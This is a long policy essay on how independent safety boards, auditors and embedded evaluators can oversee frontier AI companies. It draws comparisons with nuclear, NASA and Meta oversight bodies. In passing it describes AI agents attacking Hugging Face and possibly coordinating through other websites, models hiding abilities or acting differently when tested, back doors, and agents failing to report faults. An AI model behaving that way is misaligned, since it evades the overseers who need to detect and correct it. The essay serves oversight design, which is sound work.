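A company can make its safety advisory board more independent on its own initiative. It could give members a single four-year term, allow dismissal only for listed reasons such as leaking secrets, pay the whole term's budget into a trust at the start, and agree not to hire members for two years after they leave. The budget could cover two or three analysts whom the board chooses. These measures would cost little by an AI developer's standards, so a company that refused them would probably have reasons other than expense.

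### The case for insiders

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* argues for reviewers who work inside the company. The directors approve these internal auditors' plan of work. The auditors see how safety procedures operate from day to day and remember what managers promised to fix last year. They can also examine secret material on the company's secure systems, while an outside firm might have to take it elsewhere or do without it.

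The paper divides a safety advisory board's work into three levels. The board checks whether safety tests of the model measure what the company thinks they measure. It also examines the systems around the model, including access controls, logs and incident response, and how the company makes decisions, such as who can overrule an objection to a launch. Findings about the model go out of date fastest and cost the most to renew. Findings about decision-making last longer, but they can be misleading without the other two. For example, the credit-reporting company Equifax had written policies for handling security risks before its 2017 data breach, but had not fixed known flaws in its software.

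Insiders can also work faster than outsiders, though formal audits are slow whoever does them. High-risk areas are normally audited once a year, and even the rapid reviews that the paper describes take six to eight weeks, during which an AI research system could change dozens of times. Insiders' speed advantage comes more from software that checks controls continuously and from being present when an engineer mentions something odd.

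Internal auditors would fail most of the checks in the table because the company hires and pays them, can dismiss them and usually keeps their reports private. Reporting to the directors protects them from executives, but not from directors who also want the launch to go ahead. *Frontier AI Auditing* considers internal audit too dependent to provide credible assurance on its own. The people who understand the controls best often built them, and would need a cooling-off period within the company before auditing their own work.

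The paper on internal audit argues that the best balance is a mixed arrangement, in which a head of internal audit runs the programme and brings in outside specialists. Its example is METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and mostly did not inspect the sensitive evidence itself. This protected the company's secrets but left METR dependent on what the company told it.

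Internal auditors and a safety advisory board could protect each other to some extent. The advisory board could meet the head of internal audit without managers present, and the directors could agree to hear from the advisory board before dismissing the head of internal audit.

### Expertise and distance

Most people who understand AI research systems have worked for or taken money from the companies that build them, or hope to. Many experts also own shares in these companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that specialised non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. A board would have few experts to choose from if it excluded everyone with ties to the companies, but it would have little credibility if it ignored those ties.

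Cooling-off periods also leave people's knowledge more out of date in a field that changes quickly. The paper on internal audit cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. At that rate, someone who waited two years after leaving a company would miss six or seven releases. Their knowledge of access controls or incident response would still be useful, but their knowledge of the models might not be.

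Reviewers with no financial tie to the company may still favour it because they are friends with the people they review or share their belief that the technology will do enormous good. Reviewers whom the company once fired, or who have campaigned against it, may be biased in the other direction. Former employees of a competitor know the technology and have no ties to the company, but they may own shares in the competitor that would rise if the company's launch failed.

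A board can manage some conflicts of interest by giving members with ties to AI developers a different role. On a board of seven, for example, the chair and three other members could have no financial connection to any AI developer and come from fields such as aviation safety, computer security and statistics. The remaining three could be recent insiders, who would explain the system and debate it but not vote on decisions about a former employer. The four outsiders could ask useful questions without being AI specialists, as the Nimrod case suggests. Their majority would mean little if they deferred to the insiders on every technical point, and giving them their own analysts would help prevent this.

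Another approach is to place outside evaluators inside the company. Transluce's *Governance* lists an open letter of September 2026, with more than 200 signatories, that calls on all frontier AI companies to embed independent evaluators. An evaluator who spends months among the staff can learn much of what an internal auditor knows without being paid by the company. They will also make friends there, and may start to see the company's deadlines as their own. A reasonable compromise might be to replace each evaluator after a year, with a month's overlap to pass on what they have learned.

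## Access to information

A board can be fully independent and still know only what the company tells it. Suppose the developer of the 400-agent system gives its board a quarterly slide, and the latest one shows incidents falling by half. The members can't tell from the slide whether the agents became safer or the staff stopped looking for incidents. To find out, they need more than one kind of underlying record.

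| What the board sees | What it can find out |
|---|---|
| Models and their internals | Whether a model hides abilities or behaves differently when it suspects a test |
| Training records | What the developer rewarded, and whether it ever trained the model on its written reasoning |
| Agents' logs | What the agents did on a given night, and on whose instructions |
| Incident reports | What went wrong, how long staff took to notice, and what they changed |
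| Compute use | Whether the chips were doing only approved work |
| Minutes of safety decisions | Who objected to a launch, and who overruled them |
| Staff, in private | What the documents leave out |

Compute records are probably the best way to find a system that nobody has mentioned to the board. In a 30-day month, 2,400 chips provide about 1.73 million chip-hours. If the approved runs used 1.6 million, the remaining 128,000 could be idle time and crashed jobs, or about 178 chips running all month on an undisclosed project. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this check compute accounting. It is technically difficult, so reviewers will often have to trust the company's figures for now.

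Incident reports cover only what the company noticed and chose to write down. After the attack on Hugging Face, members of Congress complained in a letter published by Representative Casar's office that OpenAI had not released the relevant logs. Casar later wrote that the company was still withholding information, and that METR had listed as an open question whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked when OpenAI had learned that its agents might have used other websites to coordinate, and why it hadn't disclosed this. A board with standing access to logs could have investigated whether there was a broader pattern.

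### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage, ranks audits by how much the auditors take on trust. The ranks, called AI Assurance Levels, are meant for auditors, but a board can also use them to say how much others should rely on its findings.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What it still assumes | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months testing one system from outside, with some documents and interviews | The company's statements are true | The system has no glaring problems |
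| 2, moderate | Months or more, with a partial view of the models' internals, samples of training logs, compute records, past incidents and interviews across departments | The samples are typical, and the company isn't deceiving anyone | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own rules in the cases examined |
| 3, high | Years, with full access to the models and authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | There are no undisclosed large training runs |
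| 4, very high | Continuous checks by several separately chosen teams, with unannounced inspections and tests of the hardware | Nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | The company is complying, even if it is trying hard to cheat |

A level 1 audit is a poor fit for an AI research system because its conclusions cover only the system the auditor tested and give little confidence about how the company handles its internal deployments. A level 2 auditor can catch sloppiness, such as a company reporting only its best test results, but would probably miss a deliberate effort to hide something. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

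The top two levels weren't feasible when the paper came out in January 2026, mainly because the tools didn't exist. Level 3 needs compute records with cryptographic proof of which training produced which model, and software that detects undisclosed training. Level 4 needs ways to verify the chips, and logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. One tool, OpenMined's PySyft, lets outsiders run tests inside a sealed area of a chip without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tried it only on small systems that weren't in production.

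Auditors and funding are also lacking. Level 3 requires several accredited auditors to work for years, paid by someone other than the company. The paper's guess was that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. It estimates that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top levels several million dollars a year, though all these figures are very uncertain.

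A standing board has one of the advantages of level 3, because it serves for years and can compare what managers say with what they said months earlier. But without the tools it can't rule out deception, however long it serves, and its reports should state this limit.

### How far into the model

*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out how much confidence a review deserves. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what a reviewer gets into access to the model, information about it, and time.

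Access to a model has three levels. With black-box access, a tester can send the model prompts and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. With grey-box access, the tester can also fine-tune the model and see some of its internals, such as the probability it gives each possible next word. With white-box access, the tester can see all of the internals, including the activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it runs.

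Access to a model's output probabilities can greatly reduce the testing needed to find rare behavior. Suppose an agent that finds a fault in its own work fails to report it one time in 1,000. A black-box tester, who sees only the agent's outputs, would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. If the choice depends on a single word, a tester who can read the probabilities might see the 0.1% in one query.

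The information covers training data, how the company has set up the model for use, internal test results and safeguards. It can range from a bare assertion to full records. OpenAI made a bare assertion, for example, when it assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. This saved time but left METR nothing to check.

Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. A week is enough to try known methods, but rarely enough to design new ones or rerun a failed test.

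Charnock and colleagues combine these into three Access Levels:

1. Black-box access, minimal information on most subjects, and at least 20 business days.
2. Grey-box access and substantial information, over the same period.
3. White-box access, comprehensive information, and more than 20 business days.

They think companies could offer the second level today. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried full white-box access on a closed model. More access of one kind can't always make up for less of another, or for a lack of time. A back door is very hard to find without access to the model's internals, even for a tester who has the entire training dataset, and documents don't help an evaluator who has no time to read them.

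This taxonomy is for testing whether a model has dangerous abilities, so it does not cover compute records, minutes or private conversations with staff. A board could have white-box access and still not know that managers had overruled the engineer who wanted to switch the agents off.

European regulators may get a broader right of access. The AI Act mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Future of Life Institute (2026) reports that a draft of the detailed rules extends this to model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access the company gives its employees. Employee access is a useful standard for a board too, because a company can hardly argue that such access is technically impossible.

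### What evaluators have asked for

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. Under AEF-1, evaluators should get enough technical access to assess the characteristic they are studying. Where relevant, they should also get the model's standing instructions, information about its training, internal test results and known vulnerabilities. Their payment can't depend on their findings, and they have to disclose conflicts of interest.

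Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard can't stop a company from using future access as leverage. This seems right, and a better checklist wouldn't solve the problem. A board with a fixed term and a contractual right to the records would be less exposed to this pressure, because the company couldn't decline to invite it back the next month.

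By September 2026 the heads of several AI companies were calling for evaluators to work inside their companies. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from that month, set out the forum's terms. The forum said each company should take in several organisations with different expertise and let them study incidents and company practices as well as models. It also said the evaluators should have full editorial control, be free to report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff, and disclose what access they had.

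Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for placing evaluators inside AI developers. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose long before any final model existed, so testing the final model could not have caught it.

The first arrangements give less access than the companies promised. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee-level" access. In November the company announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff get six weeks on site from early December, with access to a handful of models, selected safety tests and many transcripts of earlier runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce calls this access "not comparable" to what employees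 have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad the pilots are happening at all but thinks they plainly fall short of Altman's pledge.

Under its terms, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones most likely to be doing AI research before anyone outside the company hears of them. It can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A board should seek the same right. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that auditors, like financial auditors, should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason. A board could do this by treating the company's claim as unproved and withholding approval from anything that depends on it.

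### How the nuclear weapons board lost access and got it back

A right to information can shrink even when it is written into law. The US Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to oversee safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The board makes recommendations, and the law entitled it to "ready access" to any facilities, staff and information it considered necessary.

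In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which interpreted that right much more narrowly. The order allowed the department to exclude facilities it had placed in lower hazard categories. It defined the public as people outside the site boundary, which left out the workers inside. Officials could withhold drafts and other documents written before a decision, and the contractors who run the sites had to go through the department when the board asked them for information. The department said the order updated a 2001 manual and would clarify who was responsible for what.

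The board told the Energy Secretary that the order conflicted with the law, and held public hearings on it from August 2018. It couldn't overturn the order, but it could make its case to Congress. In December 2019 Congress changed "ready access" in the law to "prompt and unfettered access", regardless of the hazard category the department had assigned to a facility, and made worker safety an explicit part of the board's mission. The department issued a revised order, 140.1A, in June 2020. The two sides still disagreed about access, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, urged them to sign a written agreement. They did so in February 2022, nearly four years after the original order.

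The department had a reasonable argument for withholding drafts. People write more frankly when they don't expect outsiders to read every version, and a board that comments too early can end up helping to make the decision it is supposed to review. But a final document rarely records objections that someone raised and then dropped. A board at an AI company could agree to wait until the decision to read ordinary drafts, as long as it gets any written safety objection at once.

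The hazard categories are a more serious problem, because the department used its own safety judgements to decide what the board could check. An AI developer could do the same by classing a system of agents as low-risk and therefore outside the board's remit. If the classification is wrong, the board will not see the evidence. The charter should let the board decide what information it needs, and require a named executive to put any refusal in writing. Even then, the company could change the charter, whereas the nuclear board recovered its access because Congress could overrule the department.

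### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Early reports, including Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), said some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

OpenAI said publicly that an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no details of what the researchers had done.

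The researchers gave their account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said the company told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but he said that talking to METR was his job. The researchers argue that the investigation had no precedent, that internal policies were still "being developed in real time", and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood.

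Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. Korbak and colleagues write that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang's case was internal to the company. She had access to an executive's email for recruiting, asked to have that access removed when she no longer needed it, and later opened a sensitive message by accident. According to the letter, she told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking to the press.

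The two accounts conflict most directly over whether the rules were clear. Someone with the policies, their dates and the messages could probably settle this in a few days, but the public has none of them. Both sides may be partly right. OpenAI may have had clear general rules on sensitive information without anyone explaining how they applied to an outside investigation that needed such information to succeed.

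*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) treats the firings as evidence against letting companies oversee themselves. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to stop working with METR. METR is one of the four organisations in the November pilots, so that hasn't happened. The effect on the remaining staff is harder to observe. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three firings, engineers who don't know which remarks to METR could get them fired have reason to say less to the next evaluator, and a board might notice only that the answers were getting shorter.

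A written rule would help both sides. It could list the people and organisations that staff may talk to, the few subjects that need permission first, and who gives it. Staff who follow the rule shouldn't face discipline for an answer that embarrasses the company. Before dismissing someone who has been the board's contact, the company could show the board its evidence. The board would then know whether the stated reason was true, without needing a veto over personnel decisions.

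### Secrecy and how to work with it

Companies have good reasons to keep some information private. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives compute and training information, both of which a board needs, as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. Anthropic has therefore started to give a METR team "employee-like" access, with METR publishing its conclusions but not the underlying records.

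METR also works with OpenAI, so its staff could carry one company's ideas to the other without meaning to. Companies negotiating a merger handle a similar problem with "clean teams", who read the confidential files but stay out of decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict. A board could likewise bar anyone who reads a company's training plans from advising its competitors for a year or two. The company can keep its most sensitive documents in a reading room on its premises, on a computer it provides.

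On-site access lets the company watch what reviewers read and which tests they run. If engineers learn the tests, they can train the model to pass them. But security staff have good reason to want a record of everything outsiders do on their network. The company could let a security team outside the project hold that record and open it to others only if there were signs of a leak.

Security is a stronger reason for secrecy than competition, since a stolen list of ways around a model's safeguards could help people do serious harm. The usual answer is to vet anyone who will see such material. The nuclear board's staff hold government security clearances, so secrecy alone isn't a good reason to refuse them access. OpenAI approves Transluce's embedded staff and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company could abuse such a veto to keep out people who ask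 awkward questions. Government vetting would be safer, or at least a rule that the company must give reasons for a refusal. On a board of seven, two members could read the most sensitive files and explain the implications to the others, who wouldn't need full clearance.

Legal privilege keeps conversations between a company and its lawyers confidential, but in the United States a company that shows them to an outsider usually loses the right to keep them out of court. Lawyers often run the investigation after a serious incident, so a company may refuse to give the board the investigation report. However, privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, and logs of the incident don't become privileged because a lawyer has read them. The board can ask for the logs and for a separate factual report by engineers. Congress passed a law that lets American banks show privileged documents to their federal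 supervisors without losing the protection, and legislators could do the same for AI.

Information the board obtains can then reach the public in a redacted report. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee receives the full version of Transluce's report. A safety advisory board that read both versions of such a report could tell the public whether the redacted version was fair without revealing what was removed.

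Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it in conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from an engineer's honest mistake, but it also lets the company keep a true and damaging remark out of the report. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can at least report the refusal.

Staff also need a way to reach the board without going through their managers. When OpenAI employees asked for whistleblower protection in 2024, the company pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). A hotline is of limited use if the complaint is about the people who answer it. The board could run its own hotline on a system the company can't read, and interview staff it chooses itself. It should interview many of them, so that managers can't easily tell who reported a problem, such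 as a monitor being off for a weekend.

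## Advice, public recommendation and the power to stop

The Atomic Energy Commission could overrule its reactor committee on the plant near Detroit because no one had to act on the committee's objections. Boards differ a lot in how binding their objections are, so it helps to place their authority on a scale.

| Level | What the board can do | What makes it enforceable | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
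| 1. Private advice | Tell managers what it thinks | Nothing, unless managers want to know | The reactor committee before 1957 |
| 2. Published advice | Tell everyone | A right to publish, and readers with power over the organisation | NASA's safety panel |
| 3. Advice that needs a public answer | Make a named official accept or reject it in writing | A deadline, and someone who notices a missed one | The nuclear weapons safety board |
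| 4. Prior approval | Keep a step from starting | Control of something the step needs, such as a licence, money or chips | The NRC, which licenses reactors |
| 5. Power to halt | Stop something that is already running | People or software that will carry out the order without asking management | The FDA, which can put a drug trial on hold |

If a board only has the power to halt a system, a slow or divided board in practice lets the system keep running. Requiring the board's prior approval avoids this, because the system cannot proceed until the board acts.

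The charter may also give the board powers it cannot enforce. Suppose it lets the board halt the 400 agents from the worked design review, but only the project team has the passwords needed to do so. The board then has to rely on the team to carry out its order. The order would be much harder to ignore if the cluster's scheduling software allocated chips to the agents only while they had the board's current approval.

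### The panel that warned about the space shuttle

In January 1967 a fire in the Apollo 1 capsule killed three astronauts during a ground test. Congress responded by creating the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel the following year. The panel cannot stop a launch. According to NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP)*, its legal duties include reviewing safety studies and operations plans "referred to it" and advising on hazards and safety standards.

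In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, who had just stepped down as the panel's chair, told a House subcommittee that he was more concerned about the safety of the space shuttle than he had ever been. NASA was putting off shuttle upgrades and repairs to its ageing ground facilities. Blomberg worried that nobody would know when the safety margin had become too thin, though he wasn't predicting an accident on the next flight.

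Less than ten months later, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Blomberg had warned about a general decline, not about foam, so even an attentive manager could not have used the testimony to prevent this accident.

In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised the panel for having too little influence. Members of Congress also criticised it, and in September all nine panel members resigned, which left NASA free to appoint a new panel. The criticism seems a little unfair, since nothing obliged NASA to follow the panel's advice. But a panel that can only advise has to be specific and persistent to have any effect, and it is easy to agree with a warning about eroding margins and then do nothing.

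Congress required the new panel to report annually to both NASA and Congress, and extended its advice to NASA's management and safety culture. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) cites a 2005 law as the basis for these changes and draws on quarterly public meetings and the panel's own fact-finding. Because Congress did not give it a veto, the panel is still at the second level of the scale, but its annual report must go to Congress, which controls NASA's budget.

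### How much credit the panel deserves for Artemis

In its report for 2025, which NASA announced on 25 February 2026, the panel recommended re-examining the plan for Artemis III. The mission was to be the first Moon landing with astronauts since 1972, and it would have come straight after a flight around the Moon. The panel objected to how many things would have to be done for the first time on the mission. Two days after the announcement, NASA changed Artemis III to a test in Earth orbit, where astronauts would practise docking with one or both of the new landers.

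The timing suggests that the panel's published advice did not prompt NASA to change its Artemis plan. *NASA Makes a "Course Correction" for the Artemis Program* (2026) reports that the agency had been discussing the new plan with its contractors for several weeks. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said the agency had reached its conclusions independently. CBS News' *NASA announces major overhaul of Artemis moon program amid safety concerns, delays* quotes him calling the panel's points "pretty obvious observations".

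Isaacman had also spoken to the panel before the report came out, and told its members that they were "completely aligned". The panel talks to NASA's managers all year, so its advice could have had an effect long before publication, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did. An administrator who wants to look decisive also has some reason to play down the advice.

The report also gave Congress something to measure the new plan against. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, said the plan appeared consistent with the panel's advice. Brian Babin, the Republican chair, supported more frequent launches but asked how NASA would deal with the panel's recurring findings. In the committee's *Chairman Babin Commends Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's 2025 Annual Report*, Babin also thanked the panel for its independent oversight. Few members of Congress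 could assess a lunar lander themselves, but they can ask why NASA hasn't followed its safety panel's recommendations.

By October the panel was worried about the next mission, Artemis IV, which is now the first planned landing. *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (Smith, 2026) reports that the panel will soon open a formal recommendation to re-examine the mission. The lander will need refuelling in space with very cold propellants, which nobody has yet demonstrated. NASA requires one uncrewed landing followed by an engine restart, but no demonstration that the lander can take off and return to lunar orbit. Charlie Precourt, a panel member and former astronaut, said the panel had been told that fuelling the lander would take 22 launches. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX is building one of the landers, put the number at six to eight.

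The wording planned for October closely follows February's, which already covered Artemis III "and subsequent missions". NASA had fixed the problem on the flight that the panel named, but the next flight had the same underlying problem. The same could happen to a safety board for AI agents if it objects to one permission and the team requests a similar one a month later.

The panel also wants NASA to declare accidents and close calls promptly. Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts on a troubled test flight in 2024, but NASA did not class the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, until February 2026. Four months later, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline*, a panel member told a public meeting that NASA was still assessing when Starliner might fly again, this time without a crew. Late classification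 matters to any board whose powers depend on how an incident is classified. If an AI company's charter requires a review after every "serious incident", managers can postpone the review by not calling an incident serious.

### Advice that the Energy Secretary must answer

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is at the third level of the scale. It publishes formal recommendations, and the Energy Secretary normally has 45 days to accept or reject each one, in whole or in part. If the Secretary rejects a recommendation, the board can repeat or revise it, and the Secretary must then publish a final decision with reasons. If the Secretary accepts it, the department has a further deadline to produce a plan for carrying it out. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat, it also sends its recommendation to the President.

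In Recommendation 2009-2, the board warned that an earthquake followed by a fire at the main plutonium building at Los Alamos National Laboratory could expose people outside the site to more than a hundred times the radiation dose in the department's guideline. The Secretary accepted the recommendation, and the laboratory removed flammable material and strengthened parts of the building. More than ten years later, the board and the department still disagreed about whether to upgrade the ventilation system to keep working after an earthquake.

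The requirement to answer seems to have helped, since the Secretary could not quietly set aside such a warning. But the requirement couldn't determine how much work was enough. Once the Secretary has accepted a recommendation, the remaining disagreements are about plans and budgets, which far fewer people follow.

The board is also vulnerable to vacancies. The President nominates members for its five seats, and the Senate must confirm them. Three members make a quorum. In early 2025 a departure left only two, so the board could no longer follow its normal procedure of voting on a recommendation. Its staff could still inspect sites and write reports, but the Secretary is required to answer the board's recommendations, not its staff's reports.

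This happened without anyone repealing the law or dismissing anyone. The board had been short of members for years, under presidents of both parties, and neglect may explain that as well as hostility does. An AI company could weaken a board in the same way by being slow to replace members who leave. A charter can prevent this by letting members stay until their successors arrive, or by letting the remaining members fill a seat that has been empty for 60 days.

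### Meta's two kinds of authority

Facebook, now called Meta, announced its Oversight Board in 2018. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* traces the decision to a recognition inside the company that executives should not make such consequential decisions about content alone. The Board had 20 members in July 2026, according to the Oversight Board (2026). It is a useful comparison because it has two levels of authority. Its decisions on individual posts are binding, and it also makes policy recommendations, which Meta must answer publicly within 60 days.

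The Board used both in the case of Donald Trump, whose accounts Facebook had suspended indefinitely in January 2021. That May, the Board upheld the suspension but found that Facebook's rules did not provide for indefinite suspensions. It left the choice of penalty to Facebook but required the company to choose one that its rules allowed within six months. Facebook set a term of two years.

Meta's Oversight Board has issued just over 200 binding decisions since 2021, or roughly 40 a year, on platforms where people post billions of items. Most of its influence therefore has to come from its recommendations. Meta had responded to 326 of them by the end of 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). Mansour reports in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* that the company has implemented 75% in full or in part.

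That percentage counts a small change to a notification the same as a new policy, and a partial step the same as a complete one. Mansour, who co-chairs the Board, describes how Meta responded to seven recommendations from March 2026 on deceptive AI-generated content. The company declined to create a separate set of rules for such content, which would have brought the other proposals together. It said it already did what one recommendation asked, called three partially implemented, and was assessing whether two were feasible. A few earlier assessments of this kind have lasted more than two years. Meta responded to all seven recommendations by its deadline, but did not fully agree to do anything new.

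Delays this long would be a serious problem in overseeing AI agents. The case concerned a fabricated video from June 2025. The Board decided it in March 2026, and Meta answered in May, about eleven months after the conflict the video purported to show. The 400-agent system could complete 120,000 training runs in the 60 days alone.

Meta can also change policy without consulting the Board. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Three months later, the Board criticised the speed of these changes. A duty to answer a board's recommendations doesn't require a company to consult the board before making a decision, so the charter of an AI company's board would need to require both.

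The Board can make such criticisms partly because its funding is held in an irrevocable trust. Meta put $130 million into the trust in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022.

### What the Board's members propose for AI

Several members want AI companies to copy parts of this arrangement. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) proposes bodies that can make some binding decisions and require the company to respond publicly to their nonbinding advice. Their members would serve fixed, staggered terms and lose their seats only for cause. The funding would be irrevocable. The bodies would publish their reasoning and judge the company against a standard that it can't change for convenience, such as human rights law or a charter it committed to in advance.

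In September 2026 another member, Suzanne Nossel, drew on the same experience in *Tying Tech to the Mast* (Nossel, 2026) to assess what effective AI oversight would require. The title alludes to Odysseus, whose crew tied him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A company might give a board a veto before it needs one for a similar reason. Its executives may be cautious today but expect to be less so when a competitor is a month ahead.

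The Oversight Board then addressed AI developers directly in an open letter on 1 October, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). According to Sina Finance's *Meta 监督委员会致 AI 企业公开信称* (2026), the letter says that any oversight body needs a diverse membership, can't work in isolation, and must be independent of the companies it oversees. An article in Just Security had made a similar case for several layers of oversight, including boards, civil-society watchdogs, academic laboratories and councils of users. It conceded that Meta's Board had flaws, among them its origin in the company.

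These authors are among the few people who know from the inside how such a board works, but they also have a stake in the answer. *What We're Working on Next* (Carozza, 2026) describes plans for the Board to involve more companies and to press for safeguards in the design of language models and AI agents.

The proposals on funding and terms would fit a safety advisory board with little change. Binding decisions are harder to transfer. Meta's Board rules on posts that anyone can read, and if it gets one wrong, the company can restore the post or take it down. A safety board for an AI research system would instead rule on a permission, such as whether the agents may edit training code. Its members would need technical help to understand the case, and they would have to rule before the agents got the permission, because nobody may be able to undo what the agents do with it.

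### Whether a board without a veto is useless

Sceptics about advisory boards could argue as follows:

1. A safety board makes a difference only when the company would otherwise take a dangerous step.
2. A company about to take such a step knows about the danger and has a strong reason to go ahead, such as a competitor close behind.
3. Advice can change its plans only by telling it something new or by making the step more costly.
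4. The board has nothing new to tell it, and bad publicity costs less than delay.
5. So advice won't prevent the harm, and only a veto could.

Companies often don't know about the danger. The Nimrod project team missed the fire risk in its aircraft. Stanford's panel often found risks that grant applicants hadn't mentioned, even though the rules required applicants to look for them. When people have missed a danger, even private advice can be enough.

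Whether an organization would rather accept bad publicity than delay its work depends on who hears the criticism. AstraZeneca published a new efficacy figure within days of its monitoring board's objection, because regulators and doctors would otherwise have doubted all the company's claims about its vaccine. The nuclear weapons board made its dispute over access public, and Congress sided with it. But an audience with the power to act may have other priorities. Blomberg spoke publicly to a committee that oversees NASA, and the shuttle kept flying much as before.

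When a board publishes an objection to an AI company's in-house system, fewer readers can act on it, since customers can't stop buying something they have never heard of. If the board can't describe the system in public, its right to publish has much less effect, and it may have no more authority than a private adviser. Sending the objection and the company's answer to a regulator or a legislative committee in confidence would preserve some of the pressure on the company.

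Publicity is also slow. The nuclear board waited about nineteen months for Congress to restore its access, and agents could do a great deal of damage in less than a day. So the sceptics are mostly right about steps that are quick, secret and hard to undo. A board needs at least the right to approve such steps beforehand. But the sceptics are wrong about the many decisions that a company can revisit next month, where a written objection may well be enough.

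### What a veto costs

The obvious drawback of a veto is delay, which has to be weighed against the harm the veto prevents. Suppose a board objects to 20 proposals in a year, of which five would have caused serious harm. If the board can only advise, the company drops four of the harmful proposals and nine of the harmless ones, and goes ahead with the other seven. A veto would stop those seven as well, preventing one serious harm but also blocking six harmless proposals. That is worthwhile if the harm is a back door in the next model, but not if it is a wasted week of computing.

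The company might instead override the board whenever a lot of money is at stake. It might then go ahead with four of the harmful proposals and three of the harmless ones, in which case a veto would prevent four serious harms and cause three needless refusals. Nobody can know these numbers in advance, but if the company must answer the board's advice in writing, there will be a record of what it overrode and what happened afterwards. That record would be good evidence about whether the board needs more power, provided that the first bad override isn't a disaster.

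A veto also makes the board partly responsible for whatever it allows. After an accident, managers can point to the board's approval, and members who voted for the system have a reason to defend it. Unlike QinetiQ, which had to sign the Nimrod safety case, NASA's panel never has to sign a launch plan, so it can criticise one freely. Members who could face blame or a lawsuit may also refuse everything doubtful, or demand so much paperwork that it obscures the real risks.

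The more a board can block, the more its membership matters to the people it might block. A chief executive who can ignore a board has little reason to care who sits on it, but one whose board can delay a model worth billions has a strong reason to prefer agreeable members, or to replace the board with a committee of directors. Weaker boards can face this pressure too. The reactor committee and the nuclear weapons board can only advise, yet the reactor committee has lost much of its remit and the nuclear weapons board has lost its quorum.

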